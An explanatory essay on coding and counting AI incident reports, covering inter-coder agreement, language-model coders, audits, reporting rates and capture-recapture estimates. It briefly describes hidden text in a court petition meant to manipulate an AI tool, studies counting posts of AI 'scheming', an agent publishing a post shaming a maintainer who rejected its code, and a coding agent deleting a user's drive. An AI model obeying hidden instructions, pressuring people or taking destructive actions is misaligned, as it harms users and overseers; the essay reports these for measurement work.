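> **Wrong advice on dose.** The system told someone to take medicine in an amount or at a time that contradicts the official leaflet. This category includes wrong advice that nobody followed, but not correct advice that the person misread. It also includes the borderline case where the system gave no dose but said "take more if you need to".

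Even a fact that looks obvious, such as who deployed an AI system, can depend on the definition used. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents to the risks that companies disclose to investors, which required deciding which organisation had deployed each system. In one case, hackers had exploited an AI system belonging to Meta. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, but the hackers don't count as deployers under the EU definition the paper used. Both answers are defensible, and the choice of definition would change the total of incidents per deployer.

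Coders should be able to give an account several codes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, records a single failure for each, the one closest to the harm. This keeps the totals simple, because they add up to the number of incidents. But in the clinic example it would record the chatbot's wrong answer and omit the filter's failure to stop the message. To show which safeguards fail, a scheme needs separate codes for what the system did, what should have stopped it, and who noticed.

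### Testing it

The usual test is to have two people code the same accounts without consulting each other. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) split its incidents at random into 40 per cent for building the categories, 20 per cent for validating them and 40 per cent for the final test. Keeping the last group apart matters because coders who have argued over an account will naturally agree on it the next time.

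Two coders will also agree on some accounts by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 invented accounts and decide, for each one, whether the chatbot contradicted the clinic's leaflet.

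| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First coder says no | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose two coders each label the same 100 accounts yes or no. Both say yes on 40 accounts and no on 35, so observed agreement is (40 + 35) ÷ 100 = 0.75. The first coder says yes 55 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. If they had guessed at those rates, both would have said yes on 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the accounts and no on 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is "moderate" on the conventional scale.

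If the scheme published a total, it would be 55 using the first coder and 50 using the second. These totals are close, but both coders said yes to only 40 accounts, while at least one said yes to 65. If the second coder replaced the first at the end of the year, the total would fall by 9 per cent even though the chatbot had not improved. The scheme should have the coders discuss the 25 accounts they disagreed on, then publish the settled total alongside the kappa from before the discussion.

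Percentage agreement is especially misleading for rare events, which are often the ones a regulator cares about. Suppose two coders read 100 accounts. Both say no to 97 and yes to one, and each says yes to one that the other rejects. They agree on 98 per cent of the accounts, but kappa is only 0.49 because they agree on only one of the three accounts that either flagged.

Kappa can't detect errors that both coders make. If they misunderstand the leaflet in the same way, they will agree on the wrong category, so somebody who knows about medicines should check a few of the accounts they agreed on.

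The kappa a scheme needs depends on how it will use the totals. It could reasonably refuse to publish a separate total for any category below 0.6, and ask for 0.8 where a total triggers an inspection or a fine. It should set these levels before testing how well coders agree. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) set its target in advance, and when agreement reached a level often called "substantial" but missed that target, the researchers rewrote the coding instructions. The cloud study reports kappas of 0.89 to 0.93 but adopted the best result from several rounds of labelling, so a new pair of coders would probably score lower.

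### How the AI Incident Database handles unclear cases

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes what the database's editors learned from more than 750 incidents. Many of the difficult cases had no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors couldn't establish when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. They also had to decide whether to record one incident or one for every family.

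A translation program that makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of people raises a similar problem. The editors propose recording such repeats as "variants", entries linked to a known incident because they involve the same cause, the same system and a similar harm. In other cases nobody can identify an injured person, as when YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election fraud content to users who already doubted the result. The database includes such cases, but Paeth and colleagues find them the hardest to analyse and compare.

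Some facts are missing. A company may have lost the logs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. A developer's own report can have the same gaps, so a legal duty to report won't remove them.

The database hosts several taxonomies, or sets of categories. One from CSET separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, classifies what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database was designed on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently, and that no taxonomy covers the whole collection. In 2024 the CSET taxonomy covered 214 incidents and the other covered 188. A percentage taken from either one therefore describes only the incidents classified under it.

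An AI reporting scheme should copy the "known" and "potential" labels in Goals, Methods, and Failures, where annotators label each entry, save the passage that supports it and write down their reasoning. On 3 March the clinic's staff could have coded "wrong advice on dose" as known, because the nurse attached the transcript, and "faulty update" as potential. Two weeks later they would have changed the second code to known, based on the company's logs. The scheme should total the two labels separately, or guesses about causes will be counted with findings.

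Deepfakes are hard to classify under this taxonomy because the software worked as designed and a person used it to do harm. CSET's developers found that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people's culture and experience affect how they classify incidents.

Sorting each incident into a single group can also make some incidents hard to find. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) divides 148 newly added incidents into ten themes. It groups an alleged stroke after surgery with the TruDi navigation system with robotaxis and delivery robots, where a hospital regulator might not think to look.

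### Language models as coders

Nobody can hand-code tens of thousands of accounts quickly, so researchers have turned to language models. The best-known example is the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). A model reads all the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database, summarises them and assigns risk categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of the harm from structured notes alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for every decision. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT, 2026) compared eight models with two human experts.

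Other researchers have checked models on different tasks. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used one to classify how organisations responded to 1,060 incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, had a model pick out incidents relevant to two questions, one about injuries or damage involving self-driving cars and the other about chatbots and self-harm. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, sorted 6,639 incidents, mostly software security flaws, into 20 categories.

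| Study | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What Comes After Harm?* | 200 incidents | 87% accurate on the response, 79% on who was responsible for it |
| Mylius | Spot checks | Severity off by one or two points in about 20% of incidents |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Three or four people per question | Kappa of 0.69 (cars) and 0.81 (chatbots) with people, who scored 0.56 and 0.68 with one another |
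| MIT | 10 incidents, two experts | Best model matched or beat the experts' agreement with each other, after changes to its instructions |
| Lambros and Wilson | 1,200 records, plus 323 checks of the models' labels | Between 13% and 93% of labels correct, depending on the category |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 100 incidents, one person | Kappa of 0.92 |

The best of these results are impressive, but several are weaker than they look. MIT's two experts reached a kappa of only 0.31 on severity, even with partial credit for near misses on the ordered scale, so a model could match them without being reliable. MIT also compared the models with the answer the experts settled on after discussion, which is probably easier to match than one person's first impression. The team then rewrote the instructions for the EU's risk levels and tested them on the same ten incidents. It acknowledges that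 the sample is small and says the next study will hold some incidents back for testing. Meanwhile, the tracker's website describes its agreement with experts as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", a standard that a fairly poor coder could meet.

Allmendinger and colleagues had a second model recode a tenth of their incidents, and the two models agreed closely on the type of risk, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. Both were Claude models from Anthropic, though, so they may make the same mistakes. Agreement varied most on who had deployed the system, with a kappa of 0.66 to 0.84.

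The errors follow a pattern that a scheme can plan for:

- **Legal categories.** Four of MIT's eight models agreed with the experts on the EU's risk levels less often than chance would predict.
- **Similar categories.** Only 13 per cent of the labels for one narrow kind of security weakness were correct, because the models confused it with its neighbours.
- **Accounts that fit nowhere.** One classifier that Lambros and Wilson tested never answered "out of scope", although about 38 per cent of the human-coded records were. A newer model found about half of these.
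- **Part of the question.** On self-driving cars, the model in the study by Mengesha and colleagues did well overall but poorly at deciding whether the harmful event itself had occurred, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80 between people.

Somebody may also try to influence how a report is coded. Atherton's list includes a petition to a Brazilian labour court with hidden text reportedly meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. A company that wanted a lower severity rating could hide similar instructions in an attachment. The coding model should therefore only be able to return a code and a supporting quotation, and shouldn't have access to other records. Schemes should also avoid using a developer's own model to code reports about that developer.

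### Auditing the model

Staff can estimate how far a model's total is off by coding a sample of accounts themselves, provided they check accounts the model rejected as well as those it accepted. For example, if a scheme receives 5,000 accounts in a year and a model marks 400 of them "wrong advice on dose", staff would need to check some of the other 4,600 as well as some of the 400.

1. Staff read a random 100 of the 400 and find that 90 are correct. The model's precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 90 per cent, so about 360 of the 400 are genuine.
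2. Staff read a random 200 of the other 4,600 and find two that the model missed. That is 1 per cent, or about 46 missed accounts.
3. The corrected total is 360 + 46 = 406. The model found 360 of these, so its recall, the share of genuine cases that it finds, is about 89 per cent.

The raw count of 400 is nearly right, but only because the false alarms and misses happen to cancel out. The audit's estimate of misses is also very uncertain. The second sample had two misses in 200 accounts, so allowing for chance, the total number of missed accounts could be anywhere from about 6 to 160. Staff who have time to read more accounts should read more of the rejected ones.

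The auditors should code each account before they see the model's answer, as the reviewer for Lambros and Wilson did. The sample has to include every kind of writing the scheme receives. Lambros and Wilson took all 323 of their direct checks from technical security notices and none from the news-style descriptions of harm, which read much more like a patient's account. If a category is rare, staff should sample extra accounts from it and allow for the extra accounts when they calculate the total.

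The scheme should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or its instructions. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In MIT's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94 per cent of the time over three runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent.

### What reading finds

A coder working from a fixed codebook can only record the categories it lists. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* examined 286 incidents to find which work tasks were involved, and dropped more than 60 because they involved no task on its list. This was reasonable for a study of those tasks, but a reporting scheme should read the accounts that don't match its list first, since they are the most likely to describe a new kind of failure.

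Written accounts also show the order of events. The codes for report 1046 are "Wrong advice on dose" and "Hospital treatment", the same as for the nurse's report from Group A. Only the call-back note shows that the patient had described the fault accurately on Monday, a day before any clinic reported it. The patient in Group C connected her dizziness with the chatbot only after talking to her neighbour. Together the two accounts suggest that the clinics could have found the fault sooner, at no cost, if receptionists had opened the transcript before correcting a patient. The totals would not have suggested this.

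A reader can also find a group of related incidents by following a hunch. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched local coverage, worked backwards and found a group of incidents that had received little attention abroad. He warns that the size of such a group depends partly on where an editor looked, so it shouldn't be treated as a frequency.

Staff can't read every account closely. A workable minimum is to read every account of a death or hospital stay, every account that fits no category, and a random 30 of the rest each month. Two people should read the same 30 and compare notes, because people notice different things.

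### Adding a category without breaking the series

The categories in a reporting scheme have to change. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) classified how organisations had responded to AI failures. Of the 23,994 labels it assigned, 9,629 (40 per cent) belonged to subcategories that the existing scheme lacked. Under that scheme, those responses would have been put in the wrong category or in none.

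Codes are easier to revise than the options on the form, because staff can return to the written accounts and code them again. To keep the totals comparable from year to year, staff should add a category only after recoding a random sample of past accounts with both the old and new sets of codes.

Suppose staff decide to move some accounts from "Wrong information" to a new category, "Contradicts the clinic's own leaflet". Suppose also that 400 of last year's 1,000 accounts were coded "Wrong information". Staff take a random 200 of the 1,000, and the same coders code each one under both the old and the new categories.

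| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 80 | 56 |
| Contradicts the clinic's own leaflet | – | 30 |
| Other | 20 | 14 |
| All remaining categories | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Under the new scheme, 56 of the 80 sampled "Wrong information" accounts, or 70 per cent, stay in that category, so last year's count of 400 becomes about 280. This year's count under the new scheme is 310. Without the recoding, staff would have reported a fall from 400 to 310, or 22 per cent. When both years are counted under the new scheme, the figure goes from about 280 to 310. Because last year's figure is estimated from a sample, it could be anywhere from about 240 to 320. Staff therefore can't conclude that the problem grew, only that it didn't shrink by a fifth.

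A language model makes it easy to recode every past account instead of a sample, which Mylius gives as one reason for building the tracker. But if people coded last year's accounts and a model recodes them under the new scheme, the results may differ because of the new categories or because of the new coder. To isolate the effect of the categories, the model has to code the past accounts under both schemes. MIT plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with a newer model and revised instructions, so the tracker's past totals will probably change even for years with no newly added incidents.

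The scheme should keep every old code next to the new one, with the codebook version and the name of the coder or model. For the first year, it should also publish counts for the changed category under both the old and new definitions, so that anyone who has quoted the old count of 400 can see how it changed.

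## Reading the counts beside the accounts

Recoding keeps a scheme's categories comparable from year to year, but the totals still count reports, and what the public wants to know about is events. The two are connected by one line of arithmetic:

reports received = events that happened × reporting probability

Suppose, in an invented example, that a national health chatbot causes 200 incidents between January and March and people report 10 per cent of them. The scheme receives 20 reports. Over the next three months the chatbot causes 150 incidents, but people report 20 per cent, and the scheme receives 30. Reports have risen by half while incidents have fallen by a quarter. Dividing by exposure doesn't solve the problem:

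| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 150 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 30 |
| Conversations | 2 million | 3 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 100 | 50 |

The scheme has data only on reports and conversations, so it would publish a steady rate of 10 per million while the true rate halved.

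The rates also depend on which conversations count as exposure. If the extra million conversations were all about opening hours, they gave the chatbot no new chances to recommend a wrong dose. Suppose 500,000 conversations in each quarter were about medicines, and all the incidents came from those. The reported rate then rises from 40 to 60 per million medicine conversations, while the true rate falls from 400 to 300. For agents, conversations are a poor measure of exposure because one request can start hours of work, so a scheme should also ask for the number of tasks or hours.

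The probability that an incident is reported is the product of the probabilities at four steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, suspect an AI system, know that the scheme exists and finish the form. If the shares at those steps are 50, 50, 80 and 50 per cent, 10 per cent of incidents are reported. A simpler form that everyone finished would double the number of reports, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

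### More incidents after improvements

Something like this may have happened in Swedish public transport. In Friman's before-and-after survey of 2,797 people in 13 regions, respondents were less satisfied and reported more negative incidents after the improvements.

One explanation, which Vanhanen and Kurri (2025) draw from her study, is that people who know that one part of a service has improved may expect more of the other parts. A passenger who has read about the new buses may now count a ten-minute delay as an incident, though she used to ignore such delays.

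There are also more mundane explanations. The changes may have disrupted timetables and made the service worse for a while. Different people answered the second survey, and almost half of those invited didn't reply. Every region in the study was making improvements, so there was no unchanged region to show whether passengers everywhere were becoming less satisfied. Accounts from respondents could have narrowed this down. Complaints about missed connections on redesigned routes would point to disruption, whereas complaints about things the operators hadn't changed would point to higher expectations.

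A company that launches a heavily advertised new model will probably have the same difficulty, because users who believed the advertisements may report errors they would have tolerated in the old version.

### A change of recording system

Between 2021 and 2024 the NHS moved from its old incident system to Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* gives the average number of incidents a month for the period when each system was dominant.

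| Physical harm | Old system, January 2021 to September 2023 | New system, July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

If the two series are joined, recorded deaths more than double, but NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely and offers other explanations. Harm grades in the old system were checked before the data became available, while records now arrive live. Staff who don't know the new system may grade harm less accurately or may have stopped recording minor incidents, and the mix of organisations has changed. NHS England also warns that the yearly growth in recorded events "must not be interpreted as the NHS becoming less safe".

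Part of the difference may come from records missing from the table. The new system received about 250,100 incidents a month in the second half of 2024, but the five grades add up to 231,700. The other 18,400 or so had no harm grade, and NHS England's early analysis suggests that most such records involved no patient. If staff would have filed them under "none" in the old system, the true rise in that category was about 16 per cent, but this would not explain the difference in deaths.

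The counts from the changeover are even harder to interpret. Most organisations kept sending incidents to the old system after joining the new one. In June 2024 the two systems together received 288,405 reports, more than in any other month of the four years. Some incidents were probably reported to both, but the records in the two systems are not linked, and NHS England has not yet worked out how many were duplicated.

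An AI scheme that changes its form or software will face the same problems on a smaller scale. It can run both systems for three months and give each event the same number in both, so that staff can remove the duplicates. The same staff should then grade a random sample of accounts from each system without knowing which system they came from. If 100 "serious" accounts from the old form and 100 from the new one look equally serious, a change in what counts as serious does not explain the rise. The published chart should have a gap at the changeover until somebody has done this work. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2024/25 (October to December 2024)* cautiously describes the old and new data as "not comparable".

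### How much goes unreported

Drug safety researchers have measured reporting probability directly by looking hard for side effects in a group of patients, then checking how many had reached the official reporting scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

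An AI scheme that used a standard multiplier from medicine to estimate total events from reports would be guessing, because these figures vary too widely. If people report 6 per cent of events, 30 reports mean about 500 events. But the rates in the middle half of the studies give totals from about 170 to 1,500, and a fair number of studies fall outside that range.

Serious events often go unreported too. In general practice the median under-reporting was 80 per cent for serious reactions, compared with 95 per cent for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95 per cent for serious reactions too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites two studies of severe skin reactions. In Canada, 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, which can be fatal, reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions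 had a report. The definitions differ, but a gap that wide between two groups of doctors is a reason not to compare countries, or companies, by the number of reports they file.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review, which found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting. A training course can therefore raise the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same. A scheme should record the dates of its own training, publicity and form changes, because people are unlikely to remember them two years later.

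A scheme can also estimate its own reporting probability. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the reactions people had reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those an active surveillance study had found per 10,000 doses used. For a chatbot, staff could read a random 2,000 of 100,000 conversations. If they find 10 harmful answers, there were probably about 500 in all, and 30 reports on the 100,000 conversations would mean a reporting probability of about 6 per cent. With only 10 cases found, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent. The method also finds only harm that is visible in a transcript, so it would miss the rejected job applicant.

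Counting reporters as well as reports takes less work. England had 10,434 open pharmacies in December 2024. Of these, 3,930 had an account with the new NHS system, and 2,535 had used it to report at least one incident. About three quarters had reported none through it, but it would be wrong to conclude that they were safer.

### Totals from news and public posts

Most public totals of AI incidents come from news articles or social media. The probability that an incident is reported therefore also depends on whether an editor thinks it is worth a story or a user thinks it is worth a post.

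The OECD's monitor takes its articles from a service that processes more than 150,000 a day. According to a note on the OECD's site, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures harm. The share would fall if the number of accidents stayed the same while articles about AI companies' stock prices doubled. The monitor's series also has a break, since the method described in OECD's *Event Registry data* applied only until November 2024.

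*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a proportion of coverage, some come and go, and some are shrinking. The paper is clear that these are proportions. A theme's share can fall even when its number of stories does not. For example, if stories about deepfakes go from 20 in 100 to 60 in 140, all other stories fall from 80 to 57 per cent of coverage, although there are still 80 of them.

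A chart of entries by month can mislead too, because it partly reflects how many incidents the editors processed. The AI Incident Database added 20 incidents in July 2024, but Atherton explained that some came from a backlog and that the additions were limited to what the editors had managed to process. He called them "only a fraction of the unknowable real total".

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts public posts instead. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system appeared to be "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursued goals its users or developers didn't want. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Their software cut the posts down in stages:

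| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a rough screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Reported incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the month beginning 12 October 2025 to 319 in the month ending 12 March 2026. Common Dreams (2026) reported that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October", which is correct only if the probability of reporting an incident and the amount of chatbot use stayed the same.

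Shaffer Shane and colleagues were more careful. They checked whether people were simply posting more, and found that posts passing the rough screening had grown by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. Growth in posting therefore explains some of the rise, but leaves a factor of about 2.9 unexplained. Several companies also released new agents during those months, which may have increased use. If agent use tripled, that alone would explain the remainder, even if each agent behaved no worse than before. The researchers have no figure for use, and they accept that the cause could be more use, a change in the models or a change in posting habits.

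The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. If the researchers had required a 6, they would have reported 182. The model they chose agreed with two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but it was tested on only 52 posts. A model that gave slightly higher scores could add hundreds of incidents to the total.

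By August the project had become the Loss of Control Observatory, and its July count was over 300, nearly double the figure for June. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the monitor's entry for this news, classes the whole story as one incident. An analyst who combined the two sources would add one incident to a count of over 300. The "record" in the headline is doubtful, because the earlier paper had already found 319 in the month to 12 March. Nobody can say which month was higher without the exact July figure and confirmation that the method hadn't changed.

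Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers posting about their own work. Its staff think this is an underestimate, and they are surely right. Such a count can give early warning of a new behaviour, and it includes technical failures that newspapers ignore. But it can't show how common these behaviours and failures are, and it reveals little about people who don't post on X.

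### Is the difference bigger than chance?

Serious harms are rare, so their totals vary a lot by chance. Suppose a chatbot harms two people in one quarter and six in the next, with equal exposure. If the risk had not changed, each of the eight harms was equally likely to fall in either quarter, like eight tosses of a coin. Of the 256 possible sequences, 74 put six or more harms in the same quarter, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is about 0.29. Statisticians call this a two-sided p-value, and by convention a difference is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With two harms in the first quarter, the second would need at least ten to meet that threshold.

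If exposure had doubled between the quarters and the risk per conversation had stayed the same, six or more of the eight would fall in the second quarter almost half the time.

The calculation assumes that one harm doesn't make another more likely, which is often false for software. The two hospital cases in the clinic example came from one faulty update, so it is safer to test the number of faults. Testing every category can also mislead, because a scheme that checks 40 categories each quarter may get a couple of false alarms every time.

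A p-value of 0.29 is also a bad reason to do nothing. Staff can read six accounts in an hour, and if four describe the same wrong dose, the staff have found a fault.

### Estimating unseen events from two sources

When two groups report the same kind of event, the overlap between them gives an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose developers report 40 events over a year, users report 30, and 12 events are on both lists. Developers therefore caught 12 of the 30 events that users knew about, or 40 per cent. If they caught 40 per cent of everything, their 40 reports imply 100 events:

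40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different events, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. Because of chance alone, the real total could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 140.

The larger problem is that the method needs the sources to be independent, and they seldom are. Dramatic events tend to reach both lists. For example, there might be 20 dramatic events, of which developers report 16 and users 12, and 180 mild ones, of which developers report 24 and users 18. If the two groups report independently within each kind, about 10 of the dramatic events and 2 of the mild ones will be on both lists. The scheme would have the same counts of 40 from developers, 30 from users and 12 on both lists, and would estimate 100 events when there were 200. Estimating dramatic and mild events separately would help, if there were enough of each.

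If companies pass their customers' complaints on to the scheme, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. If users write only when the company has ignored them, it comes out too high. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If staff recognised only 8 of the 12 shared events, it would rise to 150. Staff need the written accounts to match events, because "a wrong answer in March" could describe many events, while the chatbot's exact words usually identify one. They can use even a rough estimate to tell a minister that the 58 known events are unlikely to be all of them.

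### Comparing what people complain about

A scheme that has no exposure figures can still compare the mix of reports about different products. The figures here are invented:

| | Reports of wrong dose advice | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 120 | 12.5% |
| All other models | 40 | 1,600 | 2.5% |

The share for Model A is five times as high. Drug regulators use this ratio to look for side effects reported unusually often for one medicine. The ratio is useful because some of the reporting probability cancels out. If Model A's users are twice as willing to complain about everything, both 15 and 120 double, and the ratio doesn't change.

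The ratio is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure risk. If Model A's developer fixed a billing fault that had caused 60 of the 120 reports, the share would become 15 in 60 and the ratio would double to 10, although the medical advice was no worse. A newspaper story about Model A and medicines could also raise the ratio by prompting people to report that problem. The 15 reports may also contain duplicates. If 12 of them described one event, the count would be 4 in 109, and the ratio would drop to about 1.5. So the next step is to read the 15 accounts, which takes an afternoon.

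### When a total jumps

The same approach works for any sudden change. Staff take a random sample of accounts from before and after it, perhaps 50 from each period, or all of them if there are fewer. The same people read both sets to find out whether the events, the reporters or the form changed.

| Explanation | What the accounts would contain | What to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| More events | Recent dates, and the same unfamiliar error in several accounts | The developer's logs and release dates |
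| More reporters, or different ones | New kinds of reporter, older events, mentions of a news story or a link | Publicity, training and new legal duties |
| A different form | Events like last quarter's, under another heading | Dates of changes to the form and the codebook |

Take the invented health chatbot again, with its 20 reports and then 30. Staff read all 50 accounts and sort them by who wrote them:

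| Reporter | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff | 16 | 12 |
| Patients | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

Eleven of the 18 patients mention a "report a problem" link, which the operator added under the chatbot's answers in April. Nothing had changed for clinic staff, and their reports fell by a quarter, from 16 to 12. This suggests that incidents fell, although a drop that small could easily be luck, and the scheme's staff should say so when they publish it. The accounts give them a reason not to announce a 50 per cent rise. They also come from people the scheme used to miss, and one may describe a fault the clinics had never noticed.

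If the accounts don't settle the matter, staff can phone a few reporters and ask how they heard of the scheme. Putting that question on the form permanently would be easier.

Late reports can create a false drop in the count. If people take a month to report, the latest month always looks better than it was. Totals should therefore use the date of the event, with the most recent months marked as incomplete.

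### One vivid account taken as typical

Accounts cause the opposite mistake, often among people who distrust statistics. The highest-scoring incident in *Scheming in the wild* concerned an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When the volunteer who maintains the library turned the code down, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The story is memorable, and the volunteer has confirmed it in a post of his own, but it was the only one of the 698 incidents to score 8, and none scored 9. Most of the others were much smaller matters, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the more severe harms might have come from incompetence. In one incident, a coding agent told to clear a cache deleted the user's entire drive, including years of photographs. Someone who had read only one of these two accounts would picture either a cunning adversary or a clumsy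 one, depending on which they had read.

One reliable account is enough to prove that something can happen and may justify an immediate warning, but it doesn't show how often the thing happens. Officials and journalists also quote the well-written accounts, which come disproportionately from people with the time and education to write them.

A scheme can prevent some of this by how it publishes accounts. It should state beside every account how staff chose it and how many reports are in its category, for example "the most serious of 61 reports of wrong dose advice". It should also print a second account from that category, drawn at random. The random accounts will often be dull, but a page of them shows readers what typical reports are like.

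### When totals become targets

A manager whose bonus depends on halving the 30 reports could prevent half of the 150 incidents. She could also reach the same 15 reports at no cost by moving the "report a problem" link to the bottom of another page, which would push the reporting probability back from 20 to 10 per cent.

A company can also lower its total without discouraging anyone from reporting, by merging separate faults, playing down an injury or resetting a monitor. Rewards for high totals distort them too. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to widen its coverage. This is sensible for a collection that will probably miss most events, but it makes the database's growth depend partly on the enthusiasm of a few volunteers. In a scheme that measured companies, a leaderboard would encourage people to report one event as several.

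When a company suppresses reports, the serious share may rise as the total falls, because minor incidents are easier to hide than deaths, which tend to come out anyway. This pattern doesn't prove suppression by itself. The serious share also rose in the NHS figures, and one of NHS England's explanations is that staff had stopped giving priority to minor incidents, with no suggestion that anyone wanted to hide them.

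The overlap between sources is a better check. In the capture-recapture example, 12 of the 30 events that users reported were also in the developers' reports. If one developer's figure the next year is 3 in 30, its reporting probability has probably fallen from about 40 to 10 per cent, so its lower total is not a sign of improvement. A developer can't easily raise that figure except by reporting more, because it doesn't know which events users will report.

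Regulators will still want to reward and punish. They would do better to tie penalties to things that staff can verify, such as filing late, leaving a known event off the list or failing to fix a fault by the agreed date. They should thank clinic groups that report many near misses and take no other action, at least until an audit of the groups' transcripts shows that they are giving more wrong advice than neighbouring groups.
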